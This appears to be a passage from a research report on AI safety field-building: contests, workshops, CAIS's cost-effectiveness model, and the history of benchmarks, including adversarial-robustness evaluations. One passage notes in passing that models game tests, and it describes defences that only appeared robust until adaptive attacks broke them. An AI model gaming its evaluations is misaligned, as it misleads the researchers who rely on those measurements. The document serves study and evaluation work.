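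Bogotá does provide some of the evidence described in the table. The organiser says that most of the 25 participants had never done AI safety research. Only 13 people answered the survey before the event. Two of them had published on the subject, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. Projects from the site won four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions, out of 216 submissions worldwide. Adding the site cost about $104 per person, not counting the organiser's unpaid time or what Apart spent centrally on prizes and judging. So a cheap event with ready-made structure can get newcomers to produce safety research that judges rate highly, but these results don't show whether the newcomers go on to produce more.

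### What workshops add

Large machine learning conferences host independently organised workshops on narrower subjects. Researchers submit papers to these workshops and can present them if the organisers accept them. Space is limited, and NeurIPS accepted 63 of the 106 workshop proposals it received in 2022 (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, 2022).

One of the 63 was the ML Safety Workshop. Its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), says that, to the organisers' knowledge, it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to explicitly discuss existential risks, which are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It covered the same four areas that SafeBench later used. Unlike a challenge, a workshop sets no common task, so researchers can bring work they have already done. This makes it easier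 for established professors to take part, since they rarely have weeks free to work on a challenge.

The workshop had $100,000 in prizes. Half went to the best papers, and half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments about the risk or ways to reduce it. CAIS was in effect paying machine learning researchers to read a literature that many of them would otherwise have ignored. Authors could add the analysis as an appendix to a paper on, say, detecting unusual inputs. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised these awards next to the Trojan Detection Challenge.

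This was a good approach to field-building because writing an appendix takes much less time than a research project and still requires some reading. But a researcher could easily write one without changing her mind, collect the money and return to her old subject. Evidence of a change in interests would be in the participants' next few papers. CAIS itself didn't expect much immediate effect. Its 2023 model assumes that people's work for the workshop was no more relevant to safety than what they would have done otherwise, and allows for only a small shift afterwards.

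FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, often schedules its Alignment Workshops around major conferences, so researchers can add a day or two to a trip they are already making. More than 150 researchers attended the Singapore workshop in April 2025, the day before the ICLR machine learning conference (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025)). Over 300 attended in San Diego that December, just before NeurIPS (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025)). In 2026, more than 200 people attended in London in March (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*), and nearly 200 attended in Seoul in July, alongside the ICML conference (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)).

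Like DARPA's meetings, these bring together people who build tests and people who use them. In Singapore, Daniel Kang presented CVE-Bench, one of the benchmarks that won a SafeBench prize that month. In San Diego, he argued that benchmarks for AI agents are broken. The San Diego programme also included Andy Zou, one of the organisers of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, and a panel of the main funders of alignment research. Much of the day in Seoul was about the unreliability of the field's measurements, including tests that models game and tests graded by experts whom the models have surpassed. Governments use conferences in a similar way. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists a full-day workshop on evaluation, a panel on agent safety with CAIS, set hours for meeting the institute's staff, and results from the red-teaming contest the institute sponsored.

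The FAR.AI events also draw some of the same people back. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* lists 30 speakers, five of whom spoke again in San Diego and at least three others in Seoul. Speakers are a poor sample of attendees, though, because organisers choose them for being established. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* claims that the event fostered "a stronger community" but doesn't measure this, and attendance figures don't separate newcomers from regulars.

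One newcomer's account suggests that most attendees may be regulars. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes attending the London event after entering the field through a fellowship at Cambridge, and finding the bar to attend higher than expected. This is one person's impression, but an organiser with limited places has good reason to favour people who already work on the subject, and a workshop run that way will do more to connect researchers than to recruit them.

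The most useful figures on what happens after such a gathering come from a survey Wache reports, taken four months after an AI safety retreat, when the initial enthusiasm had had time to fade. Thirty-six people replied, about 54% of those who attended. Twenty-six had made useful connections, seven had begun research collaborations, and one had left a job to change career. The seven make up about one in ten of all attendees, even if nobody who skipped the survey began a collaboration. Wache had guessed that perhaps five people would follow through on projects, and found more than nine. Some might have met without the retreat, but the survey is direct evidence that acquaintances made at an event can lead to research, which the counts from much larger workshops do not provide.

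### The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model

In 2023 CAIS published cost-effectiveness models it had commissioned to help it choose between programmes. Three of the programmes took place at NeurIPS: the Trojan Detection Challenge, the ML Safety Workshop and a social event on machine learning safety. The models estimate the benefit of each in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

One QARY is a year of full-time work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. She works in the present and at her peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The model adjusts for anyone who differs from this description. For each participant it multiplies seven quantities together and adds up the result over a 60-year period:

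QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × researcher type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

CAIS illustrates this with an imaginary programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. Without the programme, each would work for 60 years on research with no relevance to safety. The programme raises the relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01, and every other quantity is 1. Each researcher produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the group produces 60. At a cost of $0.1 million, that is 600 QARYs per $1 million. If the relevance rose to 0.02 instead, the result would be 1,200, and it would be hard to tell the two cases apart by watching the researchers work.

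CAIS's estimates for real programmes appear below, with two hypothetical grants for comparison.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a doctoral student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying a scientist to study trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
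| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The hypothetical student and scientist both have ten times average ability. Even so, in the model, a $5,200 social event is much more cost-effective than a year of the scientist's work and more than 70 times as cost-effective as the challenge.

Two assumptions explain most of the gap between the estimates for the social and the challenge. The social cost about $15 per person and the challenge about $300. The model also counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, though a student counts for more after graduating. The social attracted many professors, whereas many of the challenge's entrants were engineers, so adding these weights raised the running estimate for the social from 34,000 to 77,000 and cut the challenge's from 1,800 to 690.

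### Where the numbers come from

In this model, a programme creates value by changing what people work on. CAIS rates trojan research as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were working on trojans before the challenge, and that the rest worked on subjects with a relevance of 0.1. Their work therefore had an average relevance of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

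It then assumed that 2% of their research would move to trojans after the contest. The new average is 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10, or about 5.15. This rise of 0.1 is the entire benefit of the challenge, apart from the short burst of work during the contest. In the model, engineers don't change what they work on at all.

CAIS estimated the 2% by asking people who had run the programmes what they thought participants worked on before and afterwards, then adjusting the answers to make them consistent. People on CAIS's side also guessed that about half of the academics were already trojan researchers and that the others would barely change what they worked on. That guess is the best available evidence on whether the members of the 70 teams that entered in 2022 were new to safety research.

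The model also includes a hypothetical "power aversion" prize. It resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but costs less and covers a subject whose relevance CAIS rates at 100, compared with 10 for trojans. If entrants start from the same average relevance of 5.05, moving 2% of their research to this subject raises the average by 1.9, which is 19 times the rise for trojans. The estimated benefit is also about 19 times as large, at 490 QARYs instead of 26. CAIS concludes that prizes should focus on the most relevant subjects. That may be good advice, but the model can't be evidence for it, because the larger benefit is just the result of multiplying by a higher relevance rating.

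### Objections to the model

One commenter read the code and found the result for the social hard to believe. It implied that the event had raised the average relevance of attendees' research from about 0.206 to 0.257, an increase of a quarter, and had produced roughly half a QARY per attendee. The commenter also noted that the code divided a total by 400 attendees, although its other settings implied an average of about 312, but was unsure of having understood the code properly. CAIS had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee.

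Half a QARY is more plausible than it sounds because the model gives professors a high weight. A professor who redirects a twentieth of one year's work to something as relevant as adversarial robustness adds 0.5 QARYs. But the model requires an average effect of about that size across everyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

Another commenter asked where the practitioners' beliefs came from, but got no answer beyond the beliefs themselves. The modellers replied that the ranking of the programmes did not depend very heavily on these estimates, because the assumed effects on relevance differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, whereas the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the seniority of participants by about seven. The commenter answered that the ranking would change if workshops in fact converted 100 times as many people as socials.

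The commenter is right. The estimated effects are close together because the practitioners guessed that they were. There are decent reasons to think they differ, since an entrant may spend weeks on trojans while a guest at a social may spend ten minutes there. If the challenge moved 15% of its entrants' research instead of 2%, and the social had a tenth of its assumed effect, neither of which seems outlandish, the two would come out roughly level at about 2,900 QARYs per $1 million.

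The modellers acknowledged most of this. They called the analysis a starting point, said that CAIS did not necessarily endorse the numbers, and described asking practitioners as "not a robust method" for estimating such an important quantity. They calculated that switching between two plausible views of how relevant different subjects are could change a programme's estimated impact more than a thousandfold. They also noted that a social event can't absorb much money, so they did not recommend dropping prizes and workshops.

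The model excludes any benefit from work by politicians or lobbyists. It also excludes the benefit of the networks the challenge published, because it counts labour and not findings.

It also discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the argument that young subjects grow exponentially and early work shapes them most. At that rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now, which is roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks safety research will become more useful as AI systems advance might instead add 20% a year, making a year of research today worth less than three months of research eight years from now. The choice of rate hardly affects the comparison between the challenge, the workshop and the social, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to run contests for professionals or support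 students. For students, CAIS's models gave 140 QARYs per $1 million for a student group and 340 for undergraduate stipends.

The model is mainly useful as a list of what to measure, most importantly the change in research topics. Treating 390, 3,300 and 29,000 as findings would be misleading.

### What became of the entrants

Apart Research has the most extensive public record of what people did after a contest, although the record comes from an appeal for donations. By November 2025, its 45 hackathons had attracted more than 5,000 participants, who submitted 485 research reports. It selects people from these events for longer programmes with mentors. It counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, or about one placement for every 170 participants.

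Apart also cites individual cases. Sami Jawhar joined METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, largely because of a hackathon project. Philip Quirke had no AI experience when he began, and has since written five papers and become a research lead. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the fellowship saved him one and a half to two years. These cases are good evidence that a weekend project can sometimes substitute for credentials and connections.

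These placements are weaker evidence about how many careers Apart changed. It designed its programme as a filter with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", and people who get through several rounds of selection might have found another way into the field. Apart says that a hackathon costs about $12,500, a place on its short intermediate programme $1,000 and a fellowship $5,000. At those prices, all the hackathons and places on its record would have cost roughly $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. If three quarters of the people placed would have found safety jobs anyway, each additional researcher cost about $150,000. Both per-person figures are rough. Apart's costs have changed over time, and it admits that it has tracked participants at its local sites only to a limited extent. If it missed some placements, the true cost per person would be lower.

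In 2023 Apart Research had more than 1,000 participants and three workshop papers. A later appeal gives 3,500 participants and 22 papers, and its most recent profile gives 6,000 participants and still 22 papers. The paper count is probably out of date, because the November appeal mentions newly accepted ones. But Apart also says that it is operating at capacity and can't support all the qualified applicants it gets. The organiser in Bogotá similarly said that there was plenty of talent and the event was cheap, but nobody had the time to keep people working afterwards. If they are right, more hackathons will produce more first reports but not many more researchers, and a sponsor would do better to pay for mentors.

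EleutherAI's summer event lasted longer than a weekend, and a number of participants kept working for months afterwards. It produced at least four workshop papers, and most of the participants who worked on them had not published before. The event covered open AI research in general, so it shows that a short event can get people to start publishing, but not that it draws them into safety research.

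Longer fellowships follow up their participants more thoroughly. MATS, which trains people in AI safety research, surveyed and interviewed participants about five months after a four-month extension programme in 2024 and found that 75% had published results in some form. That rate doesn't indicate how well contests would do, because MATS had 36 carefully chosen people and several months with each, but the surveys show that following people up is feasible. MATS's alumni survey also found a few people working on AI capabilities, including on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the underlying models. A count of placements alone would hide this. A contest that brings people into AI can also lead some of them to work on capabilities.

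The only evidence on whether the Trojan Detection Challenge brought people into AI safety research is a few individual cases, such as Di Tang's work in TrojAI and a 2023 entrant who was still writing about trojans in October 2026. Gray Swan must know how many people return from one contest to the next, but that number wouldn't show how many took up research, since people can return for the prize money.

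The modellers at CAIS recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. This would be easy for a contest, because publications are public and organisers have lists of names. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the 123 teams that signed up but never submitted anything would make a reasonable comparison group for the 70 that did, though those that submitted were probably keener to begin with. EleutherAI's rejected applicants would be a better comparison group, especially those who only just missed a place, since they wanted to take part as much as the people who got in. It would be better still for an organiser to allocate the last few places by lottery and compare the research of both groups three years later.

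## How did benchmarks come to steer the methods of machine learning?

Benchmarks also influence researchers who never enter a contest, because reviewers and funders use scores to decide what to publish and pay for. Safety benchmarks are too new to show much of this influence, but machine learning as a whole has relied on benchmarks since the late 1980s. After 2012 the field moved almost entirely to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and some scholars argue that benchmarks were a main cause. Benchmarks probably made the shift faster and more complete, but computing power and data better explain why deep learning won and why it won when it did.

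### How a score changes what people work on

Suppose there are two methods for recognising animals in photographs. Trained on a million labelled photographs, the first gets 85% of the test photographs right and the second 75%. Trained on only a thousand, the first gets 50% and the second 65%. The second method also gives reasons that a person can check. A leaderboard for the million-photograph dataset shows only that the first method is ten percentage points ahead.

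A reviewer with a dozen papers to judge can compare two methods' scores in seconds, but might need days to decide whether the reasoning behind a method is good. Reviewers therefore accept papers about the higher-scoring method more readily, and funders, who usually know less than reviewers, also rely on the scores. Students choose that method because it is more likely to get them a publication. Programmers write free software for it, universities teach it, and someone collects ten million photographs because it can make good use of them. All of this makes the method easier to improve further.

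Anyone still working on the second method has to compete with a rival method that hundreds of people have spent years refining, and has to build most of the tools alone. Some give up and switch. The second method's scores then stop improving because so few people are working on it, but to an outsider it seems to have reached its limit.

Researchers also enjoy the scores. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes Liberman, who described repeated training and testing as an "addictive" gambling game. Campolo also suggests that benchmarks suited AI because its researchers had always quarrelled, and they could agree on whose error rate was lower without agreeing on a theory of intelligence.

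### ImageNet in 2012

The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with its own competition. It held about 1.3 million pictures, far more than any academic group had labelled before. Its creators could afford the labelling because they hired people through Mechanical Turk, a website where pay could fall below the minimum wage.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, stress that its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989. But AlexNet's creators trained it on graphics cards, which were made for video games and do many calculations at once. This let them use eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters.

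Other researchers concluded that a larger network with more data would score higher, and any organisation with enough money could act on that. Facebook hired LeNet's inventor, Yann LeCun, to start a research laboratory in 2013, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind the following year. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the improvements from adding data and computing power might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed" to get them, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

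### From peer judgement to scores

Koch and Peterson cover the history of AI research from 1956 to 2021. They read the archives and interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced formal evaluation at DARPA and NIST. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for work on five approaches to AI.

They distinguish two ways a field can judge its own work. In organic evaluation, researchers read one another's papers and adopt or ignore the ideas. They weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much a result explains, and may take years to agree. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or two qualities in advance and measures them. This gives everyone a quick, clear answer, but qualities that nobody measures no longer affect the judgment.

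| Period | How researchers judged progress | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1987 | Reputation and argument, with no agreed standard | Hand-written rules and logic, in several rival schools |
| 1987–2011 | Accuracy on benchmarks, together with peer review and theory | Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models, neural networks |
| 2012–2021 | Mostly accuracy on benchmarks | Deep learning |

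According to Koch and Peterson, even organic evaluation did not work properly in the first period. The founders of AI disagreed about what intelligence was, and DARPA gave a few elite groups large grants with little oversight. Some programme managers could not assess the science, so they watched how nervous the speakers were. DARPA's speech tests replaced this with a numerical score. A statistical system beat a rule-based one narrowly in the first test and decisively in the second.

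Accuracy mattered most in the second period, but researchers also valued other qualities. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from. The second method in the animal example would have had a good learning curve. The leading theories of the time also favoured methods that were simple or needed little data and computation. Because computers were slow and datasets small, several families of methods scored about equally well, and each was popular for a time.

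After 2012, deep learning kept winning on benchmarks, and tables of accuracy scores largely replaced learning curves. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop and gets high yields but loses variety.

The revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on a feedback loop. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. The networks were also so opaque that they were harder to judge in any other way, so researchers relied on benchmarks even more. This loop would explain why both benchmarking and deep learning became dominant.

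Some of the evidence for the second half of the loop comes from a public argument in 2017. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why its methods worked. LeCun was furious, but he did not claim that a theory existed. He replied that rejecting working methods for lack of a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. If both sides were right that theory lagged so far behind, reviewers had little besides benchmark scores to judge a method by.

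The paper counts are weaker evidence. A flat count in a fast-growing field means that the other methods lost their share of attention, but their supporters may have stayed while newcomers chose deep learning. The counts also don't show whether those newcomers were chasing benchmark scores or had noticed that deep learning worked. In *The Monoculture of Machine Learning*, the machine learning researcher Bastian Rieck complains that the community ignores or even suppresses other directions, but concedes that transformers, the network design behind today's language models, have earned much of their popularity.

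### Fewer datasets, from fewer places

If benchmarks affect which methods researchers use, it matters how many benchmarks there are and who makes them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using data from Papers With Code, a catalogue run by Facebook's AI researchers that linked papers to the datasets they used. They measured how concentrated dataset use was across 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks.

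They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets for a task equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. It equals the average difference in use between every pair of datasets, divided by twice the average use. For example, if papers on a task use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, three of the six pairs differ by 60 uses and the other three don't differ, so the average difference is 30. The average use is 25, so the Gini coefficient is 30 / (2 × 25) = 0.60.

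That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, that rise would take the favourite dataset from about 62 to 70 of every 100 uses. So researchers already relied on a few datasets in 2015, and their reliance then grew moderately.

Researchers also used datasets made for a different task 53% of the time on average, according to *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (2023), Koch's own summary of the study. Most tasks had plenty of datasets of their own. One reason, Koch said in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), is that a paper needs a widely recognised dataset to be taken seriously, even if the researcher knows of a more suitable one.

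Twelve of about 400 institutions created the datasets that accounted for more than half of all use. Most of the twelve owed their position to one or two popular datasets. In face recognition, eight datasets made up 72.3% of use, and four of those were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Two of the most popular, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, contained people's faces without their consent. Researchers kept using both long after their creators withdrew them.

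Koch emphasises that the study measured concentration and did not test whether it distorted research. Some concentration is necessary to compare methods. Researchers can also try many methods on the same dataset, so a shortage of datasets doesn't by itself mean a shortage of ideas.

### Why benchmarks have worked

Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting most of the usual criticisms of them. He writes that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advised researchers to keep test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their methods to it for years. This should have made the scores meaningless (a later section explains why).

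The scores did turn out to be unreliable, since a model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even a similar one. But the rankings of models stayed surprisingly consistent. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Models that did better on it mostly did better on ImageNet too, and rankings on ImageNet carried over to many other datasets.

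Researchers tested this by building ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, using messy web data. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the field had not tailored its designs to the quirks of ImageNet's photographs.

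The ImageNot experiment doesn't address Koch and Peterson's complaint about the qualities that nobody scored. ImageNot was as large as ImageNet, and the experiment again ranked neural networks by accuracy. Another kind of method might have won with a thousandth of the data, or in a contest that scored explanation.

Benchmarks also let the field move quickly. Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students might be able to evaluate a given paper in detail, whereas a score makes its contribution clear to almost anyone. He thinks this let machine learning depend less on peer review, which is slow. The statistician David Donoho, quoted by Campolo, goes further and says that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied the common task method systematically. Even if he is right, this doesn't prove that the method was responsible, because tasks with clear right answers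 are easier both to turn into benchmarks and for a machine to learn from examples.

Protein folding shows both a benefit and a drawback of benchmarks. Structural biologists had long held a contest every two years to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind entered twice with its program AlphaFold and had effectively solved the task by 2021. It did not have to persuade biologists of a theory first, because the contest had already defined success. But Koch and Peterson say that AlphaFold has brought biologists no closer to understanding how a protein folds.

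Hardt doubts that rankings will stay as stable for language models. Their benchmarks combine many tasks, and the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with a total of 4 to B's 5. Then two weak models join the leaderboard. They rank behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

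### What a single standard may lose

In *Position*, a paper published at the ICML machine learning conference, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) discuss the ideas that a field loses when it judges nearly everything by benchmarks. They worry about losing work that looks useless now but would matter later, though they don't think benchmarks were a mistake. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means a feature that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw.

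Machine learning has repeatedly benefited from ideas and tools developed for other purposes. Graphics cards came from video games. The core of backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors that did not mention neural networks. A later researcher can reuse such an idea only if somebody has preserved it. Lotfi and colleagues say that relying on benchmarks imposes an "exaptation tax", because fewer of these ideas survive.

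They think it does so at three levels: it favours people who have large computers and engineering teams, draws those people to problems on which they can make small, steady gains, and makes it harder for unusual work to last long enough for anyone to find a use for it. They cite a study of 65 million papers and patents in which small teams more often disrupted existing lines of research, while large teams more often developed them.

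Machine translation shows how an established method can hold back a new one. Researchers had proposed neural methods by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. A new approach had to outperform systems that already had years of tuning and specialised software behind them. The LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, also attracted little interest for about a decade, and later powered voice assistants.

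All these ideas eventually succeeded, so the examples are better evidence of delay than of loss. Lotfi and colleagues reply that lost ideas are invisible, like species that die out before anyone knows what they might have been good for. That is a fair reason to keep some variety, but it leaves no way to estimate the size of the tax. They also concede that industry, the cost of computing and agreement on what works have narrowed the field.

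Their example of neural networks in the early 2000s makes benchmarks look less at fault than their account suggests. Researchers turned away from neural networks then because support vector machines, a simpler statistical method, scored better, and turned back after 2012 because neural networks had begun to score better. Each time, the benchmark showed fairly accurately what worked with the data and computers available, but researchers mistakenly treated the current ranking as a forecast.

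Their argument about safety is more convincing. Decades of use gave researchers reason to believe that better scores on image recognition or translation meant real progress. Nobody has shown this for alignment, interpretability or safety, where researchers first have to agree on what counts as success. If a field adopts a metric before agreeing on this, researchers may get very good at something that does not matter. Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to accept some papers for their novelty and others for their performance, and to choose partly at random among papers of similar quality.

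### Could computing power and data explain the same history?

Large datasets and better computing technology could largely explain the rise of deep learning. Koch and Peterson write that it took over because it was uniquely able to benefit from them, not because of any major intellectual advance.

The timing supports this, since benchmarks had been important for 25 years before 2012 and several kinds of method had flourished side by side. The main changes just before the shift were in hardware and data. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that graphics cards could make training much faster, and ImageNet followed soon afterwards. A benchmark achieves much less without enough data. Sociologists found this in 2017 when they ran a prediction contest called the Fragile Families Competition, where the data were too sparse for the machine learning models of the time.

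Companies also had their own reasons to want deep learning. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, more than three times as much as the US government. More accurate predictions make targeted advertising more profitable, so these companies would probably have built large networks even without leaderboards.

Still, the data is hard to separate from the benchmark, because ImageNet was both. The competition also ranked entries by error rate and did not penalise size, so AlexNet's 60 million parameters did not lower its rank. The same network might have lost under a rule that limited computing time or the number of training examples. Researchers would presumably have discovered the advantage of scale eventually, but perhaps after several more years of work on other methods.

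Koch's University of Chicago research page, *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, calls the move from peer review to benchmarking "pivotal" in the field's collapse onto deep learning, which is a stronger claim than the evidence can support. Peer reviewers would hardly have overlooked a ten-point improvement in image recognition. Benchmarks more plausibly affected what happened next, when reviewers gave researchers little credit for methods that were more explainable or economical.

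Language research offers a partial test of whether a wider choice of datasets keeps methods varied. Koch and colleagues found that concentration on a few datasets grew more slowly there than in the field as a whole, and language researchers also created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer. If that wider choice preserved variety, their methods should have stayed more varied than those in computer vision, but transformers quickly replaced the older network designs. More datasets were apparently not enough, perhaps because nearly all of them still ranked methods by some form of accuracy.

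## How have shared tests changed the methods of AI safety research?

Benchmarks have had much less time to reshape AI safety research than they have had to reshape image recognition, but two parts of the field have used them long enough to provide some evidence. Adversarial robustness has had public contests since 2017, while interpretability got broad benchmarks only in 2025. Researchers in both areas learned that popular methods worked much less well than papers had suggested, partly from leaderboards but mainly from a few people who tried hard to make the methods fail.

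### A contest between attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, typically a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) saw adversarial examples as a problem for AI safety as well as ordinary security, because attackers might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful AI systems.

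When a new defence passed its inventor's own tests, readers couldn't tell whether the defence was strong or the tests were weak. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, therefore organised a contest at NIPS 2017 (the conference now called NeurIPS) in which rivals tested the defences. Kurakin and colleagues considered this approach less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much more realistic than letting defenders test their own work.

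Some entrants wrote attacks, which were programs that altered photographs to fool classifiers, and others wrote defences, which were classifiers meant to withstand the alterations. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret photographs. Attackers did not know which defences they would face and could not test their programs on them first. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks.

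A defence's score was its average accuracy across all the attacks. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
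| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL's average score obscured a serious weakness in its defence. Judging by the published scores, 145 attacks counted towards the result, so a single attack that nearly always beat the defence lowered the team's score by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. A real attacker needs only one method that works. If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst result, Rafael Moraes would have won instead of coming 24th.

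TSAIL's program tried to clean each photograph before classifying it. Kurakin and colleagues note that earlier defences of this kind had failed once attackers knew about them, and the contest did not test for this weakness. The next year's contest partly fixed this. According to its proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), models and attacks would compete continuously, and attackers could observe a limited number of a model's decisions.

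### Most of the defences had only appeared to work

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set a harder test, in which the attackers knew exactly how each defence worked. They tested nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018. The papers argued that these defences held up even when an attacker had full access to the model.

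Seven of the nine methods had the same flaw. Standard tests use signals from inside the model to search for a change to the input that will fool it. These seven methods made the signals useless, so the search failed even though the model was barely harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues got past six of them completely and the seventh partly. They stayed within the limits each paper had set for attackers, so the inventors couldn't object that the test was unfair.

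Four of the seven defences fell to zero accuracy when Athalye and colleagues tested each by itself. One of the four came from Cihang Xie's group, which had come second at NIPS 2017 under the name iyswim with a defence based on random changes to the image. That defence averaged 92.4% in the contest because the attackers there couldn't see how it worked, whereas Athalye and colleagues could. Anyone who read only the contest's leaderboard would have got a very misleading idea of the method.

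Adversarial training performed best. In this method, researchers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. A version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the re-examination found nothing wrong with its published claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has failed. For example, an attacker who may change a photograph without limit should always succeed. If he doesn't, the test is broken and isn't evidence that the defence is strong. Some of them, along with Kurakin and Goodfellow from the 2017 contest, then helped write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. Researchers increasingly expected one another to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically against that defence.

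Researchers accepted this norm but found it hard to follow. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke many defences whose inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, far too many for a few experts to check by hand.

### Standardising the test

The RobustBench leaderboard deals with this backlog by giving every model the same automatic test, which runs four attacks one after another. Its organisers run the test themselves, and entrants must supply the model and a paper describing the method. Unlike the NIPS contests, the leaderboard has no closing date. The RobustBench report covers more than 120 evaluations.

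The main metric is robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a model still classifies correctly under any change an attacker is permitted to make. Nobody can try every change, so the measured score is only an upper limit. If a model gets 90 out of 100 photographs right and the attacks find a damaging change for 30 of those, it scores 60%. A better attack might lower that score but can't raise it, because the 30 failures still count. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model, and asks outsiders to try adaptive attacks.

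One model shows why both checks are necessary. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The automatic test gave 18.5%, but the pattern of results suggested that even this was too high. Croce and colleagues ran a simple further test and got 7.4%. They then added a warning that appears whenever the automatic test produces the same pattern.

To keep the test reliable, the organisers excluded three kinds of defence: those that give the test's search no usable signal, those that behave randomly, and those that run a lengthy calculation of their own before each answer. The rule was sensible, because such defences had often made tests fail without making models more robust, but it also excluded any good defence that worked in one of these ways. Croce and colleagues admit that the rule could bias the leaderboard and say they would lift it if someone found a reliable test for these defences.

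RobustBench also made more than 80 of the models available for anyone to load with a line or two of code. This broadened research, because many people had until then tested new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and some attacks had probably become too closely fitted to them.

### What the definition of an attack left out

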